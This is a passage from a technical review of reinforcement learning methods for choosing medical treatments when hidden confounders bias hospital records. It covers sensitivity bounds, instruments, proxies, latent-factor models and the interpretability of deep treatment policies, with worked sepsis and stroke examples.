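The most obvious rule is to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case death rate. In the example, this rule would withhold the drug at every value of Γ, because never treating always has the lower worst-case rate (55% against 63.75% at Γ = 4). The rule uses the worst case for both options, so it does not correct an error that favours one of them.

Kallus and Zhou instead compare each policy π with a baseline policy π₀, usually the current standard of care. If V is the average loss, such as the death rate, the regret is

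R(π) = V(π) − V(π₀).

Their method chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The death rate under the doctors' own care is known from the records to be 35%, so it needs no range. At Γ = 4, never treating could raise that rate by 20 percentage points and always treating could raise it by 28.75, so the method keeps current care. That is better than the policy learned by ordinary Q-learning, under which 40% would die, but treating everyone would save five more lives per 100 patients than current care.

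The choice of baseline matters whenever the data are inconclusive. In this method, the baseline must be a rule based on recorded information, such as "treat nobody". With that baseline, the learner would keep withholding the drug, because treating everyone could, in the worst case, add 46.25 deaths per 100 patients.

The algorithm finds the policy by repeating two steps. It first finds the weights that maximize the current policy's regret, by sorting patients by their contribution to regret and giving the high weights to those above a cut-off. It then adjusts the policy to reduce regret under those weights. Kallus and Zhou proved that if Γ is large enough to cover the real confounding, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of records grows. The guarantee also requires overlap and a policy that is not too complex, such as a shallow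 decision tree.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on 7,233 patients from the International Stroke Trial, who had received either aspirin alone or aspirin with a high dose of heparin, an anticoagulant. Adding heparin was harmful on average, as measured by a score combining death, further strokes, side effects and recovery. They then introduced confounding by deleting the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. They learned policies from the altered data and tested them on randomised patients they had set aside.

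With Γ close to 1, the policies performed like ordinary ones that ignore confounding. As Γ increased, they did better than giving everyone aspirin alone. When Γ was between about 1.35 and 1.65, they tended to give heparin to between 1% and 20% of patients. These patients had a higher predicted risk of death, according to a score that the researchers had kept out of the training data. When Γ was above about 2.5, the policies gave heparin to almost nobody. A benefit from heparin for high-risk patients is plausible, since an earlier review had noted a lack of trial evidence for this group, but a simulation with artificial confounding can't establish it.

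A second test used data with real confounding. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study suggested that hormone therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but investigators stopped the hormone therapy arm of the parallel randomised trial early because heart disease increased. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure minus an artificial bonus for treatment, which let the researchers vary how beneficial the therapy was.

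With a moderate bonus, policies that ignored confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious policy did better for some values of Γ. The cautious policy treated few women and avoided harm when the bonus was small, but it still treated too few when the bonus was large, and did worse than the policies that ignored confounding.

### Why the bounds widen over a hospital stay

A stroke patient in these tests faced one decision, whereas the standard sepsis data have up to 18 per patient. At each decision, the correction for hidden confounding multiplies a patient's weight by π_b(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u), which is at most

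π_b(a | s) + Γ(1 − π_b(a | s)).

This is always below Γ, and close to it when the treatment is rare. Over 18 decisions with Γ = 1.5, the combined factor is therefore below 1.5¹⁸, or about 1,478. If doctors gave each recorded treatment half the time, the factor could still reach 1.25¹⁸, or about 56.

Suppose an analyst limits only these combined factors and requires them to average 1. If 2% of the patients who received the drug at all 18 decisions died, the records would be compatible with a death rate of 96% under a policy of always giving it. The range would be too wide for choosing a policy, even though with a Γ of 1.5, hidden information can move a 50% chance of treatment no further than 40% or 60%.

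Namkoong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that hidden information affects only one known decision. In their sepsis case, that decision is whether to give antibiotics on arrival, when the hospital may not know about a patient's other illnesses. They assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

Their Γ comes from an older model by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. That model compares two patients with the same record, rather than one patient with the average, so the values are not interchangeable. In the severe and mild example, the odds of treatment are 4 for one group and 1/4 for the other, so Rosenbaum's Γ is 16.

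They tested the method on simulated patients, each with up to five decisions. Doctors gave antibiotics to about 69% of patients who were likely to improve and 31% of the others, which corresponds to a Γ of 5. Ordinary off-policy evaluation exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics in such data. With the new method, they could still show that starting with antibiotics was better for any Γ up to 5.6. With a simpler bound that does not require the weights to average correctly, they could show this only for Γ up to 1.75.

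Assuming that only one decision is confounded is reasonable for antibiotics but much less so for fluids and vasopressors, because a doctor may adjust these every few hours after examining the patient. Namkoong and colleagues consider evaluation almost always unreliable when hidden information affects every decision. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method, because the calculation would lose the mathematical form that makes it tractable. Beyond about ten decisions, it also became a problem that too few patients had received care that matched the policy.

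### Bounds without a product of weights

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, by Kallus and Zhou, also avoids multiplying weights across time steps. It gives each recorded state a single weight by comparing the share of time patients spend in that state under the new policy with the share under current care. The method then finds the highest and lowest long-run values of the policy across all treatment probabilities that Γ allows.

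With unlimited data these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the records and the assumptions. But the calculation is difficult, and the researchers tested it only on a two-state random walk and a nine-square grid. It also requires a process that continues indefinitely and keeps returning to the same states. That might describe care for a chronic illness, but a sepsis stay ends in discharge or death within days or weeks.

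Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, built the worst case into Q-learning, so the method works with neural networks and many measurements. Ordinary Q-learning sets the value of a treatment to the average target (reward plus discounted future value) among patients who received it. The robust version uses the lowest weighted average that Γ allows, which has a simple form:

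α × (average target) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of targets),

where α = π_b(a | s) + (1 − π_b(a | s))/Γ.

In the example with Γ = 4, α is 0.625 and the second average covers the worst fifth of patients. They all died, so that average is −100. The apparent value of treating was 16, but its robust value is 0.625 × 16 − 0.375 × 100 = −27.5, which corresponds to the 63.75% death rate in the table. Not treating has a higher robust value, −10, so the algorithm would still withhold the drug. A hospital would also need to compare the policy's worst case with the known results of current care.

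At each step, one network estimates the cut-off for the worst outcomes and another estimates the averages. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that makes the result less sensitive to errors in the cut-off. In simulations with 25 measurements, four decisions and 5,000 observations, the correction reduced how often the algorithm chose the wrong treatment at Γ = 15 from 8.2% to 0.004%. With or without the correction, estimates became less accurate as Γ rose, because the worst outcomes then make up a smaller share of the data.

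The method assumes that the hidden factor is drawn anew at each step, so the method does not cover lasting hidden factors such as frailty. With more than two treatments, such as the 25 dose combinations in sepsis studies, the bounds remain valid but can be wider than necessary. Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, where nobody knows the true values.

They also calculated how far the worst-case value can fall below the ordinary one in a simplified model with a single measurement. If the effect of a change in the patient's condition fades over time, the gap grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions. If the effect persists, the gap can grow with the square of that number, and if it amplifies, the gap can grow exponentially. Sepsis may sometimes resemble the last case, since one failing organ can damage others. Γ mattered less in this model,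 because the limit on the gap grew only with the logarithm of Γ.

### Using a set of possible models

Some researchers do not use Γ and instead consider several complete explanations of the data. Saghafian (2021), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, describes a "cloud" of causal models, each with its own account of how hidden conditions change, respond to treatment and affect measurements. Unlike most of the methods above, this one allows earlier treatments to alter the hidden factor. It scores each policy by

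α × (worst value in the cloud) + (1 − α) × (best value in the cloud),

where α is now the decision-maker's level of pessimism, from 0 to 1. Doctors could set it according to their own attitude to uncertainty.

Saghafian applied two versions of the method to more than 63,000 observations of kidney transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic. These patients take a drug such as tacrolimus to prevent organ rejection. The drug can cause diabetes, which doctors may treat with insulin. Depending on α, one version improved on the doctors' treatment by an estimated 10% to 42%, and the other by an estimated 10% to 32%. In simulations, both versions came within 0.6% of the result of the best policy under the true model, and moderate values of α worked best.

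The improvements at the Mayo Clinic are estimates from records, so their accuracy depends on whether the cloud contains a model close to the truth. Less pessimism can also be harmful. If the cloud in the severe and mild example consisted of the ranges for Γ = 4, any α below about 0.47 would make withholding the drug look better than current care, although withholding it would cause five more deaths per 100 patients.

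In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace and colleagues (2024) train several models, each with its own hidden variable, that all fit the records well, and estimate the value of a treatment under each. They call the spread of these estimates delphic uncertainty, and their algorithm penalises treatments for which it is large.

The two hospitals described earlier produce the same records, but treating everyone has a value of 40 in the first, where the drug helps, and 16 in the second, where it harms. More records would not narrow this gap. Conservative Q-learning's penalty, by contrast, guards against errors from scarce data, so it can shrink as data accumulate.

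Pace and colleagues tested their method on simulated sepsis patients and on intensive care records, and asked clinicians to rate the recommended treatments. Ratings can expose implausible doses, but neither the algorithm nor a doctor who sees only the record has the missing bedside information. The method does not require a value of Γ, but researchers must still decide how heavily to penalise disagreement among the trained models. It also gives no guarantee if none of those models captures the true explanation.

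### Justifying a value of Γ

Analysts cannot determine the correct Γ from the records, because it depends on how unrecorded information affected treatment. They usually remove a recorded variable from the model of treatment, measure how much the odds of treatment change, and judge how strong a hidden variable could be by comparison. In an example from Bruns-Smith and Zhou, removing smoking changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, and an analyst who doubts that any hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking chooses a Γ of 3.

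Kallus and Zhou removed variables from the hormone therapy data to see how much the estimated odds of treatment changed. Apart from age and other strong predictors of treatment, removing a variable changed the odds by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2. They then trained policies with different values of Γ, the assumed limit on confounding, and calculated how each would perform if the real confounding were stronger or weaker. A policy trained with Γ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value were 1.1 to 1.2. A policy trained with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to 1.2 and lost little benefit if there was less confounding.

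This comparison may understate the problem in intensive care. Removing blood pressure from a model with dozens of measurements may change the odds very little, because lactate and urine output carry some of the same information. A doctor's unrecorded reason for treating may have no such substitute. Small values of Γ also multiply over a stay, so a Γ of 1.2 allows a combined factor of up to about 27 over 18 decisions.

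Data can sometimes provide a lower limit on Γ. If doctors know that a treatment cannot affect some recorded outcome, but the two are still associated after adjustment, Γ must be at least large enough to explain that association. Kallus and Zhou recommend choosing a larger value when in doubt. If nothing is known about the missing information, they consider an infinite Γ correct, in which case no policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline.

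Researchers can also report the limit on confounding at which their conclusion changes, as Namkoong and colleagues do, and let clinicians judge whether confounding could be that strong. In the severe and mild example, this limit is 1.5, so a doctor would only need to consider whether unrecorded signs of illness could raise the chance of treatment from 50% to more than 60%. Most doctors would probably say they could, which would be enough to reject the drug's apparent harm.

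### Whether caution only preserves current practice

Critics have long considered worst-case reasoning too pessimistic. Saghafian cites the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1951 that it could lead to absurd conclusions. In medicine, the concern is that a method will rarely recommend anything new if it departs from current care only when the change is certain to help. The hormone therapy test partly supports this concern, since the cautious policy missed much of the benefit when treatment helped most women.

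*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes when this happens for a single decision. If the range of possible treatment effects for a type of patient includes zero, the best cautious rule keeps the baseline treatment for those patients. But it can change treatment for others, as the stroke policy did when it selected only a small high-risk group for heparin. How often the rule keeps the baseline depends on the strength of the evidence as well as on Γ.

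Better estimation can make the methods less cautious at the same Γ. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) introduced a new estimator of the worst case, and in simulations its policies outperformed those from Kallus and Zhou's method as confounding increased. However, even a perfect estimator would not change the ranges in the table, because they already assume unlimited data.

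Wide ranges can still help researchers decide what to test next. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* recommends using the bounds to guide further data collection or a randomised trial. Bruns-Smith and Zhou show how an algorithm that learns from new patients could start from bounds based on old records. It could skip any treatment whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, and test only the rest. In the severe and mild example, the bounds from the records would rule out neither option at Γ = 4, but a trial that randomly assigned the drug would eventually show that it prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients.

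## Correcting for hidden confounders with instruments, proxies and latent variables

Worst-case bounds leave the severe and mild example undecided, because the same records are consistent with the drug being helpful or harmful. Getting a single answer requires extra information, which could come from something that shifts treatment for reasons unrelated to the patient (an instrument), two imperfect signs of the hidden factor (proxies), or a model that infers the factor from patterns in the record (a latent variable model). Each can recover the true effect if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are often doubtful in a hospital, and analysts can only partly test them using the records.

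### Instruments and prescribing habits

Some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than others. If a rota decides which doctor sees which patient, the doctor's habit acts as a partial randomisation:

habit → treatment → outcome

severity → treatment, severity → outcome

*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) gives the two standard conditions for an instrument. It must be associated with the treatment and independent of everything that affects the outcome by another route. In the diagram, no arrow may link habit to severity, and habit may affect the outcome only through treatment.

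Suppose the rota sends half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones to keen prescribers and the rest to reluctant ones:

| | Keen prescribers | Reluctant prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients treated | 90% | 70% |
| Mild patients treated | 30% | 10% |
| All patients treated | 60% | 40% |
| Deaths | 34% | 36% |

The analyst sees only the last two rows. Per 100 patients, keen prescribers treated 20 more and had two fewer deaths, so the drug prevents 2/20 deaths per patient treated, or 10 per 100. This is the true effect, although directly comparing treated and untreated patients made the drug look harmful.

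Dividing in this way also requires an assumption about how the effect varies between patients, which in this example is that the drug lowers everyone's risk by the same 10 points. Without such an assumption, the instrument only narrows the range of possible death rates. Among keen prescribers' patients, 24% received the drug and died, and 40% did not receive it, so the death rate if everyone were treated lies between 24% and 64%. The same reasoning with reluctant prescribers gives a range of 18% to 58% if no one were treated. With no instrument and no limit on confounding, the ranges were 21% to 71% and 14% to 64%.

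*Estimating and Improving Dynamic Treatment Regimes With a Time-Varying Instrumental Variable* (Chen and Zhang, 2021) builds policies from such ranges. For a single decision, its rule treats if the range of possible benefit is entirely above zero, withholds treatment if it is entirely below zero, and otherwise follows a baseline policy. In the example, the effect of treatment could be anywhere from 46 extra deaths to 34 prevented deaths per 100 patients, so the rule keeps the baseline. If keen prescribers treated 96% of patients and reluctant ones 4%, the range would be only eight points wide and entirely above zero, so the rule would treat everyone.

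Chen and Zhang argue that sensitivity analysis never gives a reason to abandon the policy that ordinary methods recommend, which in the example is to withhold the drug, because a sensitivity model includes the possibility of no confounding at every value of Γ. An instrument can give such a reason because it adds information, and the resulting range can exclude the ordinary estimate.

### Instruments for a series of decisions

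A policy with several decisions needs an instrument that changes over time. Chen and Zhang give daily rainfall as an example and an inherited trait as a counterexample. Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision, as Q-learning does, but gives each treatment a lower and an upper Q-value. It ranks treatments by a weighted average of the two, much as Saghafian's method weighs the worst and best cases, then passes the chosen treatment's value back to the preceding decision.

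Their application concerns mothers in Pennsylvania who gave birth twice and moved in between. The decision at each birth is whether to deliver at a hospital with a high-level neonatal intensive care unit. These units have limited capacity, so a useful policy would identify the mothers whose babies benefit most. The instrument is how much further a mother must travel to the nearest high-level unit than to the nearest low-level one, which changes when she moves. In simulations, the instrument-based policies outperformed policies that ignored hidden confounding. For the birth records, the policies' true values are unknown. The instrument would fail if, for example, families who moved closer to a large hospital had also become richer, and their babies were healthier for that reason. Adjusting for recorded neighbourhood characteristics reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

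Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a stronger assumption to get a single answer. They assume that the hidden factor e simply adds to the patient's next state:

s′ = F(s, a) + e.

The doctor's choice may depend on e, but the instrument z may not. Since e averages zero at every value of z,

E[F(s, a) | z] = E[s′ | z].

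Suppose two groups of patients start with the same blood pressure, but one group's doctors favour fluids and give 300 ml more on average. If that group's blood pressure ends 3 mmHg higher, then under a linear F, each 100 ml raises it by 1 mmHg. The algorithm solves the general version by training two models against each other. One predicts the next state, and the other searches for values of the instrument where those predictions are wrong on average. Once the equation holds, a standard planning method can use the estimated F to find the policy.

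The additive assumption is strong for sepsis because e must shift the next blood pressure by the same amount at every dose. This rules out a hidden condition that makes vasopressors less effective. The basic method also draws e afresh at each step, so it doesn't account for a lasting factor such as frailty. Liao and colleagues show that subtracting one step from the next cancels such a factor, but only if it adds the same amount each time.

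They proved an upper bound on the number of records needed to learn a nearly optimal policy. The bound grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions, so going from two decisions to 18 multiplies it by 6,561. It also grows with the inverse fourth power of their measure of the instrument's strength, so halving that measure multiplies the bound by 16. A real problem might need fewer records.

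A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from small violations of its assumptions. If keen prescribers also start antibiotics sooner, and this saves one more patient per 100, the estimate in the example rises from 10 prevented deaths to 15. If the two groups' treatment rates differed by five points instead of 20, the same violation would raise it to 30.

Intensive care offers few good instruments. The treating doctor may be a poor one, because senior doctors may take the sickest patients and a team may share decisions across shifts. Researchers can't use the weather on the day of treatment with MIMIC, because its dates are shifted. An instrument that only distinguishes two kinds of doctor also cannot separate the effects of 25 dose combinations. Liao and colleagues point out that the ranges Chen and Zhang use exist only for a two-valued instrument or treatment.

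### Two noisy signs of the same hidden factor

An instrument must have nothing to do with severity. Proxies are useful because they reflect it. The method needs two, which play different roles:

severity → treatment → outcome, severity → outcome

severity → Z, severity → W

Z may influence the treatment but must not affect the outcome in any other way. W may be related to the outcome but must neither affect the treatment nor be affected by it. Among patients with the same severity, Z and W must be unrelated.

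In a hospital, Z could be a triage nurse's rating of how ill the patient looks. W could be lactate from a blood sample taken before the drug was started, if the result came back too late for the doctor to use. Adding both to the recorded state would remove some confounding, but not all of it, since each is an imperfect measure of severity. Proximal methods combine them through a bridge function, h. Among patients in one recorded state, h must satisfy

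E[h(W, a) | Z = z, A = a] = E[Y | Z = z, A = a]

for every value z. If the proxies also vary enough with severity, the average outcome from giving everyone treatment a is

E[Y | do(a)] = E[h(W, a)].

Suppose the nurse rates 90% of severe patients and 40% of mild ones as ill, and lactate is high in 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. The analyst knows none of these four figures but can see the following among treated patients:

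| Nurse's rating | Patients treated | Deaths | High lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 400 | 46% | 82% |
| Not ill | 100 | 26% | 42% |

The bridge function has two unknown values, one for high lactate and one for normal, and the table supplies two equations:

0.82 × h(high) + 0.18 × h(normal) = 46

0.42 × h(high) + 0.58 × h(normal) = 26

The solution is 55 for high lactate and 5 for normal. Half of all 1,000 patients have high lactate, so the death rate if everyone were treated is (55 + 5)/2, or 30%. The same steps for untreated patients give values of 65 and 15, and a death rate of 40%. Both death rates are correct, even though the analyst never observed severity.

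The bridge function h exaggerates the difference between high and normal lactate to make up for the noise in lactate as a measure of severity, so its values are not predictions for individual patients. For treated patients with high lactate, h is 55%, but about 49% of them died.

The conditions are easy to break. Liver disease can raise lactate and also make a patient look ill, which would link the two proxies through something other than severity. A worrying rating might lead the doctor to give antibiotics sooner as well as the drug. Most intensive care measurements cannot serve as W, because the doctor saw them when choosing the treatment. Two-valued proxies can distinguish only two levels of severity.

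### Proximal reinforcement learning

Bennett and Kallus extended this idea to sequences of decisions in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They assume that clinicians respond to the patient's true condition, which the record shows only in part. Observations made at different times can then act as proxies for that condition. For each decision, the method finds some bridge functions that replace a model of outcomes and others that replace importance weights, and it combines them much as doubly robust estimation does. The method estimates the value of one fixed policy, and they tested it in simulations and on a sepsis management problem.

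Using earlier readings as proxies removes the need for special measurements, but it assumes that those readings do not themselves affect later outcomes. This assumption may fail if, for example, a low blood pressure reading brings a senior doctor to the bedside, who then changes much more than the recorded treatment.

Instruments and proxies lead to equations of the same form, in which the average of an unknown function, given observed variables, must equal the average of an outcome. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, uses this similarity to develop one estimator for both, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. A better estimator uses a proxy more efficiently, but the proxy must still be valid. The proxy method that da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested has the same requirement. It obtained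 65% more reward than a standard method on confounded tasks, but the researchers built those tasks themselves, so they could ensure that a suitable proxy existed.

### When the record has the wrong treatment

Proxies can also help when the treatment is uncertain. A nurse may chart a dose late, or the record may show an order that nobody carried out. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, treat the true action as hidden and the recorded one as a noisy copy. The patient's next state also depends on the treatment actually given, so it provides a second source of information about that treatment.

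The algorithm starts with a guess at the probability that each patient received each treatment. It uses those probabilities to fit models of clinicians' choices, recording errors, rewards and next states, then updates the probabilities from the models and repeats. The method assumes that the recorded action is right more often than a random guess would be. It also assumes that, given the current state and true action, the recorded action, the reward and the next state are independent of one another.

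In simulations where between 5% and 30% of actions were recorded incorrectly, standard methods were biased. The new method's 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 98% of runs. Bian and colleagues then applied it to 500 stays in MIMIC-III, each with 20 decisions about whether to give intravenous fluid. The table shows the discounted total of SOFA scores under three policies, where lower is better. The comparison method is a doubly robust estimator that assumes the record is correct.

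| Policy | Standard estimate (95% interval) | Allowing for misrecorded treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.29 (63.78–68.79) | 62.10 (60.16–64.04) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.91 (64.27–69.55) | 65.92 (64.30–67.53) |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 (62.42–71.88) | 68.63 (67.03–70.22) |

The correction turns an inconclusive comparison into a clear preference for always giving fluid. However, the intervals are only as reliable as the method's assumptions. The method assumes that the SOFA score and the next state are unrelated, but they are probably related because the score is calculated from organ measurements of the kind that also describe the next state. The method also assumes that clinicians chose fluid using the recorded state alone. If they responded to hidden severity, the algorithm could misclassify a difference in severity as a difference in the treatment given.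 Requiring 20 complete decisions also excludes patients who died or recovered early.

### Inferring the hidden factor with a network

A latent variable model tries to reconstruct the confounder itself. The usual diagram adds an arrow from severity to the patient's measurements:

severity → measurements, severity → treatment, severity → outcome

treatment → outcome

An encoder network reads the measurements x, treatments a and rewards r, and outputs a probability distribution q for a hidden factor u. A second network tries to reproduce the record from u. Training maximises

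E_q[log p(x, a, r | u)] − KL(q(u | x, a, r) ‖ p(u)).

The first term is high when u helps explain the record. The second is a penalty that grows as the inferred factor moves away from p(u), the distribution the researchers assumed in advance. The system then estimates a treatment's value using the "do" formula given earlier, with the inferred factor as u.

Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato applied this approach to reinforcement learning in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018). They combined the inferred factor with an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. Their system outperformed standard versions on control tasks and images of handwritten digits, which they had modified to include confounding. Because they had added the confounder themselves, they knew that it existed and roughly what form it took.

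The time series deconfounder, which Bica, Alaa and van der Schaar published in 2020, uses the pattern of treatments to estimate a hidden factor. If a patient tends to receive antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation together, even after allowing for the recorded history, something unrecorded may be prompting all three. A recurrent network learns a factor that makes the treatments independent of one another. The researchers test whether the model can reproduce realistic treatments for other patients, then add the factor to an ordinary model of treatment effects.

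The method requires that every hidden confounder affect at least two treatments. It could detect mottled skin, for example, if that prompted doctors to give both fluid and vasopressors. But crackles in the lungs might only lead a doctor to withhold fluid, and the pattern of treatments would then give no sign of the confounder. On MIMIC-III, adding the inferred factors improved predictions of white cell count, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. These predictions were for the treatments patients actually received, so the improvement does not prove that the method better estimates what would have happened under other treatments.

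### Is the inferred factor the real confounder?

The central difficulty is that the two hospitals described earlier have identical records, though the drug helps in one and harms in the other. A latent variable model can reproduce both hospitals' records with or without a factor for severity, so a network's estimate of the drug's effect would depend on its design and assumptions. Rissanen and Marttinen examined a widely used model of this type in 2021 and found that it worked in some simple cases but estimated effects incorrectly when its latent variable was misspecified or the data were complex.

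In 2019, Alexander D'Amour criticized the deconfounder by showing that a model can describe the treatments perfectly and still leave their effects undetermined. Yixin Wang and David Blei, who had proposed the original method for a single point in time, replied that their theory assumes the treatments reveal the hidden factor precisely, which can happen when there are very many treatments.

That assumption creates a problem with overlap. If treatments reveal severity exactly, patients of a given severity receive only certain combinations of treatments, so the effects of other combinations on those patients cannot be estimated from the data. Wang and Blei therefore limit the method to effects for which enough overlap remains. Sepsis policies usually involve only two treatments, though repeated decisions may reveal more about a hidden factor that persists over time.

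Yin, Liu and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach to mechanical ventilation with their deconfounding actor-critic network. They worried that rewarding only survival would penalise helpful settings when patients died for other reasons, so they added a short-term reward for changes in the patient's condition. They also resampled and reweighted patients to make those who received different treatments more comparable. The network outperformed the alternatives they tested on partly simulated data and two intensive care databases, MIMIC-III and AmsterdamUMCdb. The researchers also adapted a policy learned on one dataset to a smaller dataset from another source.

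Despite its name, the network has no general way to recover a confounder that the record does not reflect, because it balances patients on their recorded history. The results from the two databases are off-policy estimates, so the same confounders can bias them too.

### Confounders that are missing only at the bedside

Some confounders are available to researchers during training but not to the system used at the bedside. For example, clinical notes can reveal why a doctor chose a treatment, but a tool that reads only numerical fields cannot use them. Privacy rules or anti-discrimination laws may also exclude a variable. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, show how to use such variables to correct for confounding during training while learning a policy that does not need them.

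The common shortcut is to delete them from the training data, which turns them into unmeasured confounders. Kim and colleagues keep them in the denominator of the importance weight:

π(a | recorded history available at the bedside) / π_b(a | full recorded history).

If the training data in the running example included severity, these weights would give the correct death rate of 30% from treating everyone. The hospital could then adopt the correct policy, which is to treat everyone, without measuring severity at the bedside. If severity were deleted from the training data, the estimate would return to 42%.

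In simulations with 8,000 patients and five decisions, policies trained after deleting the variables got worse as confounding increased, and their confidence intervals often missed the true value. Policies from the new method did nearly as well as policies that could use every variable at the bedside. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, however, the two training methods produced policies of similar value. Knowing the disease subtype at the bedside still improved decisions considerably, while a cognitive test score and four biomarkers added almost nothing. Correcting the bias and measuring the variable are therefore separate benefits. The researchers provide a test of whether a measurement is worth its cost. The method still relies on sequential ignorability given the full training record, so it cannot correct for unrecorded confounders, such as a clinician's impression.

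### Moving a policy to another hospital

A policy that is right for one hospital may be wrong for another with different patients. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine data from several places to estimate effects in a new one. In their simplest case, without hidden confounding, one source shares the target's outcomes for each kind of patient and another shares its mix of patients:

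expected outcome in the target = E₂[E₁[Y | x, a, W] | x].

Here x is the patient's recorded condition, a is the treatment, and W is another characteristic that the treatment does not affect. The subscripts mark the two sources. For example, W could be severity. If 50% of treated severe patients and 10% of treated mild patients die at one hospital, and 30% of patients like the target's are severe at another, then treating everyone in the target would lead to a death rate of 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%.

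When severity is hidden, the framework uses instruments and proxies to estimate each piece before combining them. It then chooses a policy using a cautious estimate of its value, because the data are limited. Liao, Ren and Yang support the approach with proofs and numerical experiments. Researchers must know in advance which parts of the process the hospitals share. This is hard to establish if, for example, one hospital moves dying patients to comfort care earlier than another and the records do not show it.

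### Comparing assumptions and tests

The table compares the methods that address hidden confounders or hidden treatments directly.

| Method | What must be true | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument ranges (Chen and Zhang) | Something shifts each treatment and affects outcomes in no other way | Simulations; birth records |
| Instrumental value iteration (Liao and colleagues) | The same, and hidden factors only add to the next state | Theoretical guarantee |
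| Proximal reinforcement learning (Bennett and Kallus) | Two suitable proxies vary enough with the hidden condition | Simulations; a sepsis problem |
| Hidden actions (Bian and colleagues) | No hidden confounder; recording errors unrelated to outcomes | Simulations; 500 sepsis stays |
| Latent factor in actor-critic learning (Lu and colleagues) | The model's form is close to the truth | Modified benchmarks |
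| Time series deconfounder (Bica and colleagues) | Every hidden confounder affects several treatments | Simulations; MIMIC-III |
| Deconfounding actor-critic (Yin and colleagues) | The recorded history reflects the confounders | Partly simulated data; two intensive care databases |

Simulations can show that a method gives the right answer when its assumptions hold. Tests on hospital records show that the method runs on real data, but they cannot show that its assumptions hold there, because the right answer is not known. Comparing the estimates with a randomised trial, as researchers did for the confounders they found in cancer patients' notes, would be a stronger test. None of the intensive care results in the table includes such a comparison.

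Instruments and proxies are easier for doctors to question than inferred factors. A doctor can say whether keen prescribers also give antibiotics sooner, or whether liver disease affects both proxies. An inferred factor is a list of numbers with no units or names. It may represent frailty, a shortage of beds or both, and retraining the network may produce a different list. If the policy uses that factor, a clinician questioning a recommendation has to judge both the choice of treatment and the network's estimate of what the record omits. Even a clinician who knows the patient is not frail cannot tell which number to correct.

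## Why deep treatment policies are hard to interpret and audit

To check a deep policy's advice, a clinician first needs to know how the system represents the patient, but an encoder may summarise the record as 128 numbers with no clinical names. Replacing the network with a table of patient groups does not necessarily help. Tao, Qin and colleagues, whose sepsis system *Delphi* combines a network with written rules, object that the AI Clinician's 750 patient groups lack clear clinical meaning. A doctor can look up a group's average blood pressure, but the group need not correspond to any diagnosis.

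The Q-value is also hard to interpret because it averages over every course the illness might take without showing which courses matter most. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how a change in the value of one state affects the values of others. In the earlier example with options A and B, the learner preferred A because confounding at a decision four hours later made withholding a drug look beneficial. A doctor would not find this reason in the patient's current measurements.

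A Q-value also assumes that doctors will follow the policy from then on. Suppose giving fluid now has a value of 60 because the policy would start a vasopressor in the next window, while starting the vasopressor now has a value of 55. If the doctor on the next shift tends to wait longer, giving fluid now might be worth only 50, and starting the vasopressor now would be the better choice. A doctor who consults the system only once needs the value of each treatment followed by ordinary care, which requires a different Q-function.

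Treatment policies are harder to audit than diagnostic software, whose output can usually be compared with a correct answer. If a program flags a mammogram, a biopsy can show whether the patient has cancer, and the hospital can count the program's errors. Nobody can check a vasopressor dose this way. Whether a patient given the recommended dose survives or dies, the outcome might have been the same with a different dose or without the drug. Doctors' choices cannot serve as the correct answers either, since the policy is supposed to improve on them.

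### Explanations after the fact

Researchers often respond with a post-hoc explanation, an account of a black-box recommendation produced after the fact. Feature attribution, a common type, divides a network's output among its inputs. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory. It measures how much the expected output changes when one input becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known. The contributions φᵢ then add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output:

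f(x) = E[f(X)] + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Feature attributions depend on which output the researchers explain. Age and organ failure may dominate the attributions for a single Q-value because they lower a patient's expected survival at any dose. To learn why the network ranks one dose above another, a doctor needs attributions for the difference between the two doses' Q-values.

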